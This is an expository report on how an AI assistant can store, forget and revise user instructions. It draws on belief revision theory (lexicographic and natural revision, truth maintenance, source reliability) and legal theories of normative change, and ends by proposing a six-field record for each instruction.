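The later messages may confirm or overrule the oldest one, and in both cases it no longer matters. Once a user has written "on Friday" and "include the table", in either order and whether or not either is negated, every world of the report example is in a group of its own. The assistant can then forget any older message that concerns only those two matters.

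With only two messages, there are at most two groups, the worlds where the newer message is true and the worlds where it is false. The older message is then redundant in just four cases:

- It is true in every world.
- It contradicts itself.
- It is equivalent to the newer message.
- It is the exact negation of the newer message.

After two messages, user A's history is p, p ∧ q. None of the four cases applies, so the assistant must keep p ("Friday") even though p ∧ q implies it. Lehmann's I5 would delete it, so his agent can't tell A from B.

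When A writes "not both", the history becomes p, p ∧ q, ¬(p ∧ q). The third message negates the second, so it separates the same pairs of worlds and takes precedence. The assistant can therefore forget the second message. The assistant must keep p, because each later message has the same truth value in p¬q and ¬pq, and only the first message ranks p¬q higher. It can store A's three messages as "on Friday" and "not both", and B's as "include the table" and "not both".

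The same reasoning applies to repetitions. If the history is p, q, p, where p is "on Friday", the assistant can delete the first p because the last one determines the result. Under I4, it would delete the last one instead. Deleting the first p is safe only for lexicographic revision. If the assistant uses ranks that grow with repetition, it may have to keep both copies, or at least a count.

### Why a safe deletion stays safe

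Deleting a redundant message doesn't affect later revisions either. The full and shortened histories produce the same ordering, and lexicographic revision uses nothing else from the history, so the two are strongly equivalent. *Forgetting in short and heterogeneous sequences of belief revisions* (Liberatore, 2025) also derives this from the condition on groups. A new message can only divide existing groups into smaller ones, and if the oldest message was true throughout a group, or false throughout it, the same holds for each part.

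A message that the assistant needs now may become redundant later, as A's request for both did when "not both" arrived. It is therefore worth retesting old messages from time to time.

Liberatore also proves that earlier messages can't spoil a deletion. If the messages after some input settle it, the assistant can delete it however many others came before. But an input in the middle of a history can be redundant for a different reason. Consider:

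1. "On Friday, with the table" (p ∧ q).
2. "If it goes out on Friday, include the table" (p → q).
3. "On Friday" (p).

The third message doesn't settle the second, because the table could still be in or out once Friday is fixed. The second is still redundant, because the first already puts pq ahead of p¬q. The first is also redundant, because the second and third settle it. The assistant can safely delete either one, but if it deletes both, only "on Friday" remains and it has forgotten the table.

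An assistant can avoid this by deleting only messages that later ones settle, and it can delete all of these at once. The newest message that separates any two worlds decides their order. Since the two worlds agree on every later message, those messages can't settle it, so the assistant keeps it and no comparison changes. In the example, this rule deletes the first message and keeps the other two.

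The rule also limits how long the history can become. Each message the assistant keeps must split at least one group of worlds left by the newer messages. Two yes-or-no matters give four worlds, and three splits are enough to separate them all. The assistant therefore never has to store more than three messages, however long the conversation about Friday and the table goes on. For n matters the limit is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 1,023 for ten matters. Real conversations will seldom come near that, as the case of ten independent instructions suggests.

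Deletion doesn't always produce the shortest history. Suppose the assistant receives four messages, each describing one world: "neither", "the table, not on Friday", "Friday, without the table" and "both". It can delete the first, because the other three already rank that world last, but it must keep those three. It could get the same ordering from two different messages, "include the table" followed by "on Friday", but only by rewriting its history. Liberatore treats this as the more general problem, in which any shorter history will do if it yields the same ordering. A summary of a conversation, such as one that an AI system writes, could in principle be tested the same way.

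### How hard is the test?

To show that an assistant cannot safely delete the oldest message, it is enough to find two worlds that agree on all later messages but disagree on the oldest. For A's "on Friday", the worlds p¬q and ¬pq are such a pair. A pair is quick to check once found, but showing that a deletion is safe requires ruling out every such pair.

Liberatore proves that testing redundancy under lexicographic revision is coNP-complete, even for histories of two messages. The class coNP consists of problems in which a "no" has a short, easily checked proof, and "complete" means that every other problem in the class can be translated into this one. A method that always works in polynomial time exists only if P = NP, which is still an open question. A single long message can make the test hard, because the assistant may have to find out whether the message contradicts itself.

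In practice, equivalence can be checked with satisfiability solvers, programs that search for a world that makes a given formula true and can often handle large formulas. Liberatore's formula has two copies of each yes-or-no matter, one for each of two worlds, and is true when two given histories order these worlds differently. If the solver proves that nothing satisfies the formula, the histories are equivalent. The assistant can use this to check whether a deletion or a complete rewriting leaves its history equivalent to the original.

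The test can be easier when the messages are Horn formulas. These express facts, rules such as "if it goes out on Friday, include the table", and prohibitions such as "not both", but they can't express "at least one of the two". All of A's messages are Horn formulas. For two Horn messages, Liberatore gives a polynomial-time test that relies on the negation of one Horn formula rarely being equivalent to another Horn formula. With arbitrarily many Horn messages, the problem is coNP-complete again. Liberatore leaves open how many messages it takes for the problem to become hard, but suspects that three may be enough.

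### Histories that mix kinds of revision

So far, the assistant has revised in the same way every time. Liberatore (2021), in *On Mixed Iterated Revisions*, argues that this is often a mistake, using a variation on the red bird example. A friend tells a hunter that there is a strange bird in a thicket, and the postman adds that he saw something red there. The hunter throws three stones into the thicket and nothing flies out, so he concludes that there is no bird. The inputs are the same as before ("bird", "red", "not a bird"), but now it makes sense to give up "red" as well, because the friend and the postman were evidently playing a joke on him. Natural revision does give up "red", so it is right here, although it was wrong about the animal we saw for ourselves.

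Then a policeman tells the hunter that it is illegal to shoot red animals. This general rule holds whatever is in the thicket, so the hunter should accept it by lexicographic revision. Finally, he hears feathers. There is a bird after all, so perhaps the postman told the truth and it is red. If the hunter had deleted both reports when he decided they were a joke, he couldn't draw this conclusion.

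An assistant that uses different kinds of revision for different messages must store which kind it used for each one, along with the content. It could still keep a purely lexicographic history if it translated the other messages as they arrived. Natural revision by a message has the same effect as lexicographic revision by a description of the most plausible worlds that fit the message. If A's assistant applies natural revision to "not both", it can record "on Friday, without the table". In refinement, new input only breaks ties, as when a user writes "if nothing else decides it, send it on Friday". The assistant can record this as a lexicographic message by putting it at the beginning of the history, as though it were the oldest.

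Liberatore reduces ten kinds of change to lexicographic revision. For some of them, such as refinement, this means restructuring the history. The assistant doesn't have to do that explicitly, because an algorithm can work on the original sequence and give the same results with a polynomial number of calls to a satisfiability solver.

Recording the kind of revision also helps with A's second message, because whether an instruction may be forgotten can depend on how the user meant the next one. If A meant the second message as an addition to the first, lexicographic revision is appropriate and the assistant must keep "on Friday". If A meant it as a new brief, very radical revision fits better. This puts the worlds that fit the input first, in their old order, and ties all the others. Since "on Friday" is true in every world that fits the new brief, and the other worlds are tied whatever A said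 before, the assistant can delete "on Friday" immediately. Lehmann's I5 is correct for new briefs.

Mixing types of revision can make redundancy harder to test. Under lexicographic revision, we can compare two worlds just by reading the messages. Under natural revision, we also need to know whether a more plausible world fitted the message when it arrived, which requires a search. A later message may also undo the effect of an earlier one by tying worlds that the earlier one had separated. Severe revision does this when it moves the most plausible worlds that fit the message to the front and ties all the other worlds that were at least as plausible as those.

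Liberatore proves that the test is Dᵖ-hard even for one natural revision followed by one severe revision, if the worlds aren't all tied at the start. The test is then at least as hard as deciding, for two unrelated formulas, whether the first is satisfiable and the second is not. If all worlds are tied at the start, the test is still NP-hard for some mixtures that include lexicographic revision. If NP and coNP are different, as most computer scientists believe, then a pair of worlds or any other short proof can't always show that a message is needed.

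Even for mixed histories, though, a polynomial number of calls to a solver is enough. Mixing only lexicographic and very radical revisions adds no difficulty, because comparing two worlds remains easy. A pair of worlds that the two histories order differently is therefore again a short proof that a message must stay. So an assistant that distinguishes additions from new briefs can test its history about as easily as one that treats every message as an addition.

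## Must the reasons and sources behind a rule be remembered?

Users often explain why they want something. Suppose a user writes "use the cheap supplier, because the budget is frozen", and a week later writes "the budget is no longer frozen". If the assistant stored only the rule about the supplier, the new message is consistent with the rule set, so by vacuity the assistant keeps the rule and goes on ordering from the cheap supplier. If it also stored the reason, it can work out that the rule has lost its basis, and either drop the rule or ask whether it still applies.

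Storing the reason as just another statement isn't enough. Let b be "the budget is frozen" and s be "use the cheap supplier". The table shows five ways to record the user's first message and what an assistant that uses lexicographic revision accepts after each of two possible replies.

| Recorded as | After "the budget is no longer frozen" | After "don't use the cheap supplier" instead |
|---|---|---|
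| s | Cheap supplier | Not the cheap supplier |
| b, then s | Cheap supplier | Not the cheap supplier; budget frozen |
| b ∧ s | Supplier open | Not the cheap supplier; freeze forgotten |
| b, then b → s | Supplier open | Not the cheap supplier; budget not frozen |
| b → s, then b | Supplier open | Not the cheap supplier; budget frozen |

Only the last row gives the right result in both cases. In the fourth row, the assistant concludes that the budget freeze is over when the user rejects the cheap supplier, because "if the budget is frozen, use the cheap supplier" is newer than "the budget is frozen". The inference is logically valid, but the user meant the freeze as a reason to use the cheap supplier, and rejecting the supplier doesn't imply that the freeze is over.

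### How a truth maintenance system uses reasons

Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent needs to remember its reasons for its beliefs. On a foundations theory, an agent holds a belief only as long as it has a satisfactory reason for it. On a coherence theory, the agent keeps a belief as long as it fits with its other beliefs, wherever it came from. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle 1992) compares the two. The usual example of a coherence theory is AGM, and the usual example of the foundations approach is Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system, which he later renamed a reason maintenance system.

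The system stores nodes and reasons. A node stands for a belief, a rule or any other item, and is "in" if the system currently holds it and "out" if not. A reason has the form (I, O, c), where I and O are lists of nodes and c is a single node. If every node on list I is "in" and every node on list O is "out", c must be "in". A premise has a reason with two empty lists.

With u for "use the usual supplier", the budget example works as follows:

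1. The assistant records three reasons: ({}, {}, b) makes the freeze a premise, ({b}, {}, s) makes it a reason for the cheap supplier, and ({}, {s}, u) selects the usual supplier unless the cheap one is in.
2. The system puts b in, then s. Because s is in, u stays out.
3. The user writes that the budget is no longer frozen. The assistant deletes the reason for b, and b goes out.
4. The only reason for s requires b, so s goes out too.
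5. With s out, the reason for u applies, and u comes in.

If the user had also preferred the cheap supplier for its fast delivery, s would have had a second reason and stayed in. The reason ({b}, {}, s) also remains on record after step 4, so if the company freezes the budget again, the assistant only has to restore b for the system to bring back the cheap supplier.

A noncircular argument must also support every node that is in. Suppose the assistant orders in bulk because it uses the cheap supplier, and stays with that supplier partly because it orders in bulk. When the freeze ends, the two rules support only each other, so both go out.

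Some collections of reasons don't determine a unique result. For example, the reasons ({}, {x}, y) and ({}, {y}, x) allow either x or y to be in, but not both. The system then aims for the state closest to its previous one, but only approximates it because the exact calculation is slow. Doyle therefore denies that minimal change matters only to coherence theories.

The system doesn't interpret its nodes, so the program that uses it has to mark which ones are contradictions. When a contradiction node becomes "in" (believed), a separate procedure traces the arguments for it back to assumptions, which are nodes believed only because some other node is "out" (not believed). It then defeats one of those assumptions. It never removes premises, so if the assistant recorded both "frozen" and "not frozen" as premises, the contradiction would remain. It would be safer to record the freeze as an assumption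 that holds unless the user withdraws it.

### Harman's objection

In *Change in View* (1986), the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued against the foundations approach. By Doyle's account, he drew on psychology experiments in which people rarely remembered why they believed something, and often went on believing it after the original evidence had been discredited. Harman concluded that people don't keep track of which beliefs support which. He also thought they don't have to, because a person may go on accepting something unless there is a special reason to stop. In *The dynamics of belief systems* (first published in 1990), Gärdenfors argued that people seldom lose the justification for a belief, so keeping track of sources takes far more effort than it is worth.

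Doyle replies that a useful program doesn't have to reason the way people do, and that people may prefer one that reasons differently if it gives them better results. A program that records reasons also doesn't have to act on them. A later system that Doyle built with Michael Wellman uses recorded reasons only when it seems convenient.

Doyle also shows that the foundations approach can accommodate Harman's principle. The system can give a new node an extra reason that holds unless someone directly challenges that node. But if the assistant did this for s, it would keep the cheap supplier after the freeze ended, since nobody has challenged the supplier itself. A designer would have to decide which rules to protect this way.

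Harman's principle is less helpful to an assistant than it seems. The end of the freeze is a special reason to reconsider the supplier, but the assistant can recognise it as one only if it has stored the connection between the freeze and the supplier. Pollock and Gillies argue more generally, in *Belief Revision and Epistemology*, that no account of revision can work if it is based only on an agent's beliefs and their logical relations. They argue that it must also include the arguments that support the beliefs, and allow for the defeat of those arguments.

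Doyle objects that Gärdenfors does not analyze how much computation keeping reasons requires. If no reason depends on a node being out, updating the system takes, at worst, time proportional to the cube of the number of beliefs involved. If some reasons do, the time can grow exponentially, but it can also grow exponentially when an agent revises by a fixed ordering of its beliefs. In the budget example, keeping the reason takes little effort because the user has already written it down, and the assistant only has to avoid deleting the words after "because".

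### Can an ordering contain the reasons?

Gärdenfors also argued that an agent in AGM may not need to store reasons separately, because its ordering of beliefs may already contain them. In his example, we believe that it is raining and that Oscar is wearing his hat. If we stop believing that it is raining, we keep the belief about the hat only if a dry day with the hat is more plausible to us than a dry day without it. We would rank them that way if Oscar wears his hat in any weather, but not if he wears it only because of the rain.

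The last row of the budget table works the same way. After the assistant adds b → s and then b, it ranks the no-freeze worlds with the cheap supplier equally with those without it, so when the freeze ends it leaves open whether to use that supplier. The ordering can also represent a second reason for the rule. If the assistant adds d → s and d, where d is "the cheap supplier delivers fast", it keeps the rule after giving up either b or d, but not after giving up both.

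Reasons are harder to recover from an ordering. Gärdenfors borrows Spohn's definition, by which one belief is a reason for another if giving up the first would mean giving up the second. By that definition, neither the freeze nor the fast delivery is a reason for using the cheap supplier, because the assistant would keep the rule if it gave up either one. Gärdenfors acknowledges that the definition also permits circles of reasons. An assistant with only the ordering could therefore behave correctly but be unable to explain why it uses the cheap supplier.

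Doyle left open whether either theory could fully represent the other. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* proves that the two are mathematically equivalent. The choice between them is then a matter of convenience, and here Doyle has the better case. New information usually comes as a reason, and many users will explain their instructions, while none will supply a ranking of worlds. It is therefore easier to store the reasons and calculate an ordering from them when necessary.

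### Stalnaker's coins

A reason is only as reliable as its source, and the user may have learned about the freeze from the finance director or from an old spreadsheet. Stalnaker argues that one can say little of substance about repeated revision without representing this kind of information explicitly. One of his counterexamples targets C2, which makes an agent disregard a message that the next one contradicts. Pacuit, Pedersen and Romeijn (2013) retell it in *When is an example a counterexample?* as follows.

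Someone flips two fair coins and puts each in a closed box. Alice reports heads in box 1, and Bert reports heads in box 2. Then Carla, who is more reliable than either of them, reports tails in box 1, and Dora, who is as reliable as Carla, reports tails in box 2. Finally Elmer, the most reliable of all, reports heads in box 1. All the witnesses are independent. Elmer has said nothing about box 2, so we should trust Dora and conclude that box 1 shows heads and box 2 shows tails.

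C2 leads to a different answer. Carla's and Dora's reports arrive together, so the agent revises by "tails in both". Elmer's report contradicts this, and by C2 the agent must end up with the beliefs it would have had without hearing from Carla and Dora. It would then have believed Alice and Bert, and Elmer's report would only have confirmed Alice's. The agent therefore concludes that both coins show heads, which means a report about box 1 has changed its belief about box 2.

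It helps to split the message into separate statements, as with "not on Friday, but do include the table". Delgrande and Jin (2012) let an agent revise by a set of statements, and distinguish the set {α, β} from the single statement α ∧ β. But the agent needs to know when to treat statements separately, and Stalnaker notes that the theory does not determine what counts as a single input and has no way to represent independent sources. For example, if Carla and Dora had used the same faulty instrument, Elmer's correction of Carla would be a good reason to doubt Dora too.

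### Putting the reports into the worlds

Perhaps the example shows only that the worlds contain too little information. Friedman and Halpern suggest that an agent with an unreliable sensor should distinguish the reading from the state of the world that the sensor measures, and accept only that the sensor gave that reading. In the coin example, the inputs then become "Carla reports tails" and "Elmer reports heads". These don't contradict each other, so C2 doesn't apply.

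Pacuit and colleagues work this out with probabilities, but only orders of magnitude matter, so we can use ranks. A world's rank rises with each report that is false in it, and after each round we subtract the lowest rank from all ranks. If the reports are independent, a false report adds 1 if it comes from Alice or Bert, 2 if it comes from Carla or Dora, and 3 if it comes from Elmer. In the linked version, the two reports in a pair tend to be right or wrong together. If one of Alice's and Bert's reports is false, the rank rises by 2, and if both are false, it rises by only 3. For Carla and Dora the figures are 3 and 4. HT means heads in box 1 and tails in box 2.

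| World | Independent: after Alice and Bert | after Carla and Dora | after Elmer | Linked: after Alice and Bert | after Carla and Dora | after Elmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| HT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| TH | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| TT | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The same five reports lead to HT if they are independent and to HH if they are linked. Pacuit and colleagues conclude that Stalnaker's example is underdescribed, since it doesn't specify what kind of independence he means. They offer their models as a defence of AGM, but the models also support Stalnaker's main point, because the agent reaches the right answer only if it has information about how the sources are related.

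*Belief Revision with Unreliable Observations* (Boutilier, Friedman and Halpern, 1998) develops the general theory, in which an agent needn't believe what it observes. In one example, a market researcher thinks a person earns $30,000, $40,000 or $50,000, and expects the person to exaggerate. The person reports $60,000 on one questionnaire and $70,000 on the next. The researcher concludes that the salary is $50,000, because people who exaggerate more each time would answer this way. The success postulate thus fails for the salary, although the researcher has no doubt about what the person wrote.

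Including reports in the worlds greatly increases the number of worlds. The coins alone give four. Pacuit and colleagues allow for a report on each box in each of three rounds, so each world must settle eight yes-or-no questions, two about the coins and six about the reports, which gives 2⁸ = 256 worlds. Every further report doubles the number, so twenty reports about the two coins give over four million. Boutilier and colleagues note that in the general theory, the agent may have to rank every possible combination of observation history and state of the world.

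### When the sources can be forgotten

The agent can usually avoid most of this. Boutilier and colleagues consider the case in which the plausibility of each report depends only on the state of the world, not on earlier reports (the Markov assumption). The agent then needs only a rank for each world and a rank for each possible report in each world. When a report arrives, the agent adds the two ranks for each world, then subtracts the lowest total from every total. The new ranks summarize everything the report implies about the world, so the agent can forget who made it. In the independent version of the coin example, four ranks and a reliability figure for each witness are enough.

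Sometimes the agent can leave the reports out of its worlds and just rule out the worlds that don't fit what it learned. Pacuit and colleagues draw on a condition called coarsening at random, which identifies when this shortcut gives the right probabilities. *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* has an example in which the shortcut fails. A woman is often outdoors and hardly ever in her basement, but her children often leave the basement light on, so among the worlds where the light is on, those where she is outdoors are more plausible than those where she is in the basement. But if she sees that the light is on, she is probably in the basement, because she would be unlikely to see it from outside.

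An assistant must remember its sources if a later message may be about them. Suppose Carla and Dora had swapped boxes, so that Dora reported tails in box 1 and Carla reported tails in box 2. If the reports are independent, the ranks after four reports are the same as before. Then someone reveals that Carla was guessing. In the original story, we should go back to Alice's report and conclude HT. After the swap, we should go back to Bert's and conclude TH. As with users A and B, the two histories produce the same state but require different responses, and this time even numerical ranks don't distinguish them.

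The same thing can happen with the budget. If the user writes "ignore that spreadsheet, it's from last year", the assistant has to know which of its rules depended on the spreadsheet.

The assistant can do this by storing each report with its source, so it doesn't need millions of worlds. *Iterated Belief Change Due to Actions and Observations* (2014) describes an agent that keeps its observations together with a ranking of their reliability. When observations conflict, the agent discards as few as possible and keeps the most reliable. In the coin example, it keeps Elmer's report, discards Carla's, keeps Dora's, discards Bert's and keeps Alice's, which gives HT. If Carla turns out to have been guessing, the agent can delete her report and repeat the procedure. But a reliability ranking can't express that Carla and Dora used the same instrument, so the assistant would have to record that separately,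 for instance as a shared reason for believing both reports.

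## What must a record of instructions hold that a record of beliefs need not?

It matters whether Carla was guessing because a report about a coin can be false. An instruction such as "Send the report on Friday" is neither true nor false, so no evidence can refute it. It stops applying when someone with enough authority withdraws or replaces it, or when its time or task ends. If we replace "believed" with "in force", some parts of the theory of belief revision therefore fit instructions better than others.

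Alchourrón and Bulygin (1981), in *The Expressive Conception of Norms*, explain how logic can apply to instructions. On the expressive conception, a command and an assertion can have the same content and differ only in the speaker's act. "The report goes out on Friday" is a prediction if a colleague asserts it and a task if a manager commands it. Either way, the content is an ordinary statement, so it picks out a set of possible worlds and has logical consequences.

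The success postulate suits instructions better than beliefs. In *Time, Defeasible Logic and Belief Revision*, Tamargo, Martinez and colleagues (2021) consider the postulate reasonable when an authority enacts a new norm, although it can make an agent's beliefs irrational.

The analogy is weaker for the past. When we find out that a belief is false, we conclude that it was false all along, but an instruction that a user drops was in force until then, and the assistant was right to follow it. AGM has no explicit representation of time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, so it can't express this difference.

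### Cancelling and countermanding

Suppose a user has asked for the report on Friday. "Don't send it on Friday" commands the opposite, while "You needn't send it on Friday" only cancels the request. Alchourrón and Bulygin use this difference to distinguish two kinds of conflict. An authority that commands both p and ¬p has issued inconsistent commands, while an authority that both commands and rejects p has incompatible attitudes to the same content, which they call ambivalence.

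Contraction is belief revision's counterpart to cancelling, but not all of AGM's postulates for it suit instructions. The recovery postulate requires that an agent who gives up a belief and then adds it back regain everything it lost. Suppose the user has asked for Friday and the table, then writes "you needn't do even one of the two", and later "do at least one of them after all". By recovery, the assistant must again do both. The postulate is controversial for beliefs too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and stops believing she had a child. If they later hear from a reliable source that she did have one, recovery requires them to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

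A cancellation can also matter after the instruction it cancelled is gone. Alchourrón and Bulygin call an action negatively permitted if nobody has prohibited it, and positively permitted if an authority has rejected a prohibition of it, which can happen before any prohibition exists. Suppose one user has never mentioned Fridays, and another has written "you may send reports on Fridays". If each then writes "send nothing on Fridays", the assistant can add the first user's prohibition to the rule set, but the second user's conflicts with the earlier permission, and the assistant needs a way to determine which prevails. An assistant that stores only commands can't tell the two users apart, because it has no record of the permission.

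Alchourrón and Bulygin therefore consider keeping two sets, one of commanded contents and one of permitted contents. To find what is in force, we remove the negation of every permitted content from the commanded set. They show that permitting p and rejecting ¬p have the same effect on the commands, so a record of rejections could replace a record of permissions.

### Priority and date

A new rule can conflict with several old ones together without contradicting any of them alone. In *Normative Change*, Maranhão, Casini and colleagues (2022) imagine a code with two rules: Brasília is the capital of Brazil, and the federal administration must be in the capital. Lawmakers then enact a rule placing the administration in Rio de Janeiro. Courts could drop either old rule or both. A preference for newer rules protects the rule about Rio, but it doesn't determine which old rule to drop if both date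 from the same day.

Alchourrón and Makinson (1981), in *Hierarchies of Regulations and their Logic*, supply the missing information by imposing a partial ordering on the code, a ranking that may leave some regulations uncompared. The ranking does not depend on the regulations' dates, so an old constitution can outrank a recent statute.

They use the ordering for two purposes. The first is derogation, which removes a regulation and whatever else implies it. There are often several ways to do this. A remainder is a largest possible set of the regulations that no longer implies the unwanted one. To stop the Brazilian code from implying that the administration must be in Brasília, we can keep either the rule about the capital or the rule about the administration, so there are two remainders. The ordering of regulations also orders the remainders, which can select one. If the rule about the capital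 ranks higher, we keep it and drop the rule about the administration.

The second purpose is to draw conclusions from a code that contradicts itself, which Alchourrón and Makinson call delivery. They prove that for finite inconsistent codes, delivery is exactly as powerful as derogation followed by the choice of a remainder.

Alchourrón and Bulygin conclude that judges change the law when they resolve a contradiction by ranking one rule above another, because the lower rule then applies no more than if the legislature had removed it. They also deny that removal is more permanent, because a legislature can soon re-enact a rule and other judges may follow a ranking for many years. Their account of which rules apply at a given time is convincing. But an assistant that ranks one instruction below another can use the lower one again if the ranking changes, which it can't do if it has deleted that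 instruction.

Lawyers combine priority with two other criteria, as Maranhão and colleagues explain. A rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority, a later rule over an earlier one, and a specific rule over a general one. Authority takes precedence over the other two criteria, which can conflict with each other. Suppose a new statute lets companies that operate federal roads exploit the roadsides commercially, while an older rule lets electricity companies use roadsides for their lines. If a road company wants to charge an electricity company for this use, the newer rule supports the charge. The older rule is arguably more specific, but this is disputable because the newer rule is more specific about roads. AI companies also publish priority rules for their assistants, but a ranking of authorities can't settle a conflict between two instructions from the same person.

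### When a later rule overrides an earlier one

A later instruction can override an earlier one in some cases but not others. *On Properties of Update Sequences Based on Causal Rejection*, by Eiter, Fink and colleagues, studies sequences of logic programs, which are sets of if–then rules. Each program updates the ones before it. A later rule overrides an earlier one only when the conditions of both hold and their conclusions contradict each other.

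Suppose a user writes "copy Ana on every report", and later "if a report is confidential, don't copy Ana". The second rule overrides the first for confidential reports, but the assistant must keep the first because it still applies to all other reports.

Rules in a logic program also work in only one direction. If the assistant recorded the second message as an ordinary logical statement, it could combine that statement with "copy Ana" and infer that the current report isn't confidential. Nobody said so, and a logic program doesn't draw this conclusion. One-way rules would also prevent the error in the budget example, where rejecting the cheap supplier led the assistant to conclude that the freeze was over.

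To compute the result, Eiter and colleagues translate the whole sequence into a single program. They give each rule a marker that blocks the rule when a later, unblocked rule contradicts it. They then ask whether an agent can incorporate each update as it arrives, or must keep the full sequence and evaluate it when a question arises. The two methods agree for some classes of programs but not in general. The approach also violates many of the postulates for revision, partly because its results depend on the exact form of the rules.

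### Ending a rule from now on or from the start

Governatori and Rotolo (2010), in *Changing legal systems*, study two ways of ending a law. Abrogation usually ends it from that point on and leaves its past effects in place. Annulment also undoes its past effects, as if the law had never existed.

Tamargo and colleagues illustrate the difference with an Italian act of July 2008 that suspended criminal proceedings against the prime minister during the term of office. While proceedings are suspended, the time limit for prosecution doesn't run. Suppose a prime minister took bribes at the beginning of 2006, and the act ends at the beginning of 2011. If parliament abrogates the act, the suspension still counts, so only two and a half years have run. If the constitutional court annuls it, five years have run. The act is no longer in force in either case, but prosecutors have more time left if parliament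 abrogated it.

A user can end an instruction in two ways. Suppose an assistant has been copying Ben on every report. "From now on, leave Ben out" means the user's wishes have changed. "Ben was never supposed to get these" means the instruction was a mistake from the start, and the assistant may have to ask Ben to delete the copies. Berger and colleagues make a similar distinction between update, which concerns a changing situation, and revision, which concerns new information about an unchanging one.

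Governatori and Rotolo first tried to model both operations with belief revision. One method stores only a legal system's conclusions and removes some of them. Suppose a law imposes the top tax rate on high incomes, and Nino has a high income. The stored conclusions are that Nino's income is high and that the top rate applies. If we then correct the evidence about Nino and remove the first conclusion, the second remains, which changes the law so that the top rate applies whatever the income.

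Removing the rule itself works better for annulment. But after an abrogation, some of the rule's earlier conclusions may need to survive, and the system cannot derive them without the rule. We could add these back one by one, but someone would first have to decide which ones survive. Governatori and Rotolo imagine a law that counts people with incomes below €5,000 as needy, and another that gives needy people free council housing. The legislature then lowers the limit to €3,000 and grants needy people medical aid. Jurists may decide that existing tenants above the new limit keep their homes but no longer count as needy, since they would otherwise also qualify for medical aid.

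Retroactive changes cause a further problem, because what held on a given day can then depend on which version of the law is consulted. Suppose a legal system contains only the fact A. A second version adds the rules "if A, then B" and "if B, then C", with effect from the first day, and a third removes "if A, then B", also from the first day. Under the original version, only A held on the first day. Under the second version, A, B and C held. Under the third, only A held, although the rule "if B, then C" was also in force.

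Governatori and Rotolo therefore represent a legal system as a series of dated versions, each with its own timeline. Every rule has one date for the version it belongs to and another for when it is in force within that version. Annulling the Italian act removes it from the 2011 version's timeline from 2008 onwards. Abrogating it keeps the rule in that version but leaves it without content from 2011 onwards, so it produces no new conclusions.

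An annulment also has to undo conclusions that depend on the annulled rule, but only if nothing else supports them. In one of Governatori and Rotolo's examples, a leads to b, b and c together lead to d, and either d or f leads to e. The facts a, c and f all hold. Annulling the first rule removes b and d, but e remains because f also leads to it. If lawmakers abrogate the rule instead, b, d and e can all remain.

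An assistant needs dated versions for the same reason. Suppose it sent Ben a copy on Tuesday, and on Thursday the user writes that Ben should never have been on the list. The assistant didn't disobey, because Ben was on the list in Tuesday's version, but it now has something to put right, because under Thursday's version he should not have received the copy. If it overwrote its only timeline on Thursday, it could no longer tell that it had obeyed on Tuesday. It can reconstruct Tuesday's version from the user's messages, without storing a complete copy of every version, if it records when the user gave each message and the date from which that message applies.

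Rotolo (2010), in *Retroactive Legal Changes and Revision Theory*, is less critical of belief revision. Under some restrictions, methods that revise the rules themselves can capture important aspects of annulment and abrogation.

### A record with six fields

These distinctions suggest what an assistant should store about each instruction. The record below is new to this report, and the histories are invented. Each row compares two histories that differ in only one field. Both allow the same behaviour now but call for different behaviour later, so by the merging test for epistemic states, the record needs that field. The example assumes that the higher-priority instruction wins, or the later one if priorities are equal.

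| Field | First history | Second history | What happens later | Right response to the first | Right response to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | "The board meets on Saturday", then "send the report the day before the board meets" | "The board meets on Saturday", then "send the report on Friday" | The board moves its meeting to Sunday | Send it on Saturday | Send it on Friday |
| Time given | "On Friday" on Monday, then "include the table" on Tuesday | The same two messages, both on Tuesday | On Wednesday: "forget what I told you yesterday" | Friday; the table is open | No instructions |
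| Priority | "On Friday" from the manager, then "include the table" from a colleague | The same two messages, both from the colleague | It turns out that both can't be done | Friday without the table | The table, and not on Friday |
| Scope | "Write in French", for the board's copy | "Write in French", for every copy | After the board's copy, the user asks for a staff copy | The language is open | French |
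| Expiry | "Copy Ana", until Friday | "Copy Ana", with no end date | The next report goes out on Monday | No need to copy Ana | Copy Ana |
| How it ended | "On Friday", then "you needn't send it on Friday" | "On Friday", then "don't send it on Friday" | "Send it by Saturday"; the report is ready on Friday | It may go out on Friday | It must wait until Saturday |

In the first row, both sets of instructions have the same consequences until the meeting moves, so the assistant must store what the user wrote. Maranhão and colleagues describe a similar pair of legal codes. In both, an age limit of 14 follows from the definition of legal competence, but the second code also states the limit outright. If lawmakers raise the age of competence to 16, the limit in the first code rises too, but the old limit may survive in the second.

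The assistant can't replace dates and priorities with a single ranking of its instructions, because the ranking doesn't show where a new message belongs. Suppose that in one case the manager asks for Friday and a colleague then asks for the table, while in another the colleague asks for the table and then for Friday. Friday ranks above the table in both cases. But if the colleague now writes "not on Friday", the assistant should keep Friday in the first case and drop it in the second. The first case also shows that the success postulate holds for instructions only if the person giving them has enough authority.

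Scope and expiry could be part of the content, as in "if the copy is for the board, write it in French". Separate fields are more convenient because users and lawmakers often change them separately. Tamargo and colleagues imagine a tax exemption for 1984 to 1986. The government revokes it for the last two years, reinstates it for 1985, and then revokes it for 1985 and 1986 again. None of these changes affects the exemption for 1984. They also store the same exemption for March and for April as two separate rules, because lawmakers may later have reason to change only one.

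Expiry also affects which old messages the assistant may delete. Under lexicographic revision, a message is redundant once a newer one exactly negates it. But suppose a user writes "send the report on Fridays" and later writes "do not send the report on Fridays", with the second instruction applying only until the end of the month. When it expires, the assistant should return to the old schedule, but it can't if it has deleted the first message. It must therefore keep an instruction for as long as anything that overrides it might expire first.

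The last field also needs a date, to distinguish "from now on, leave Ben out" from "Ben was never supposed to get these". Tamargo and colleagues record four kinds of time for each legal norm: when it joins the legal system, when it is in force, when it applies, and when its effects hold. Italy enacted its 2018 budget law on 23 December 2017, and the law came into force on 1 January 2018. But one paragraph applied only from 2019, and some tax effects covered cases from December 2017. An assistant will seldom need all four, but a user may well write on Monday that a rule starts on Thursday and also covers work already done.

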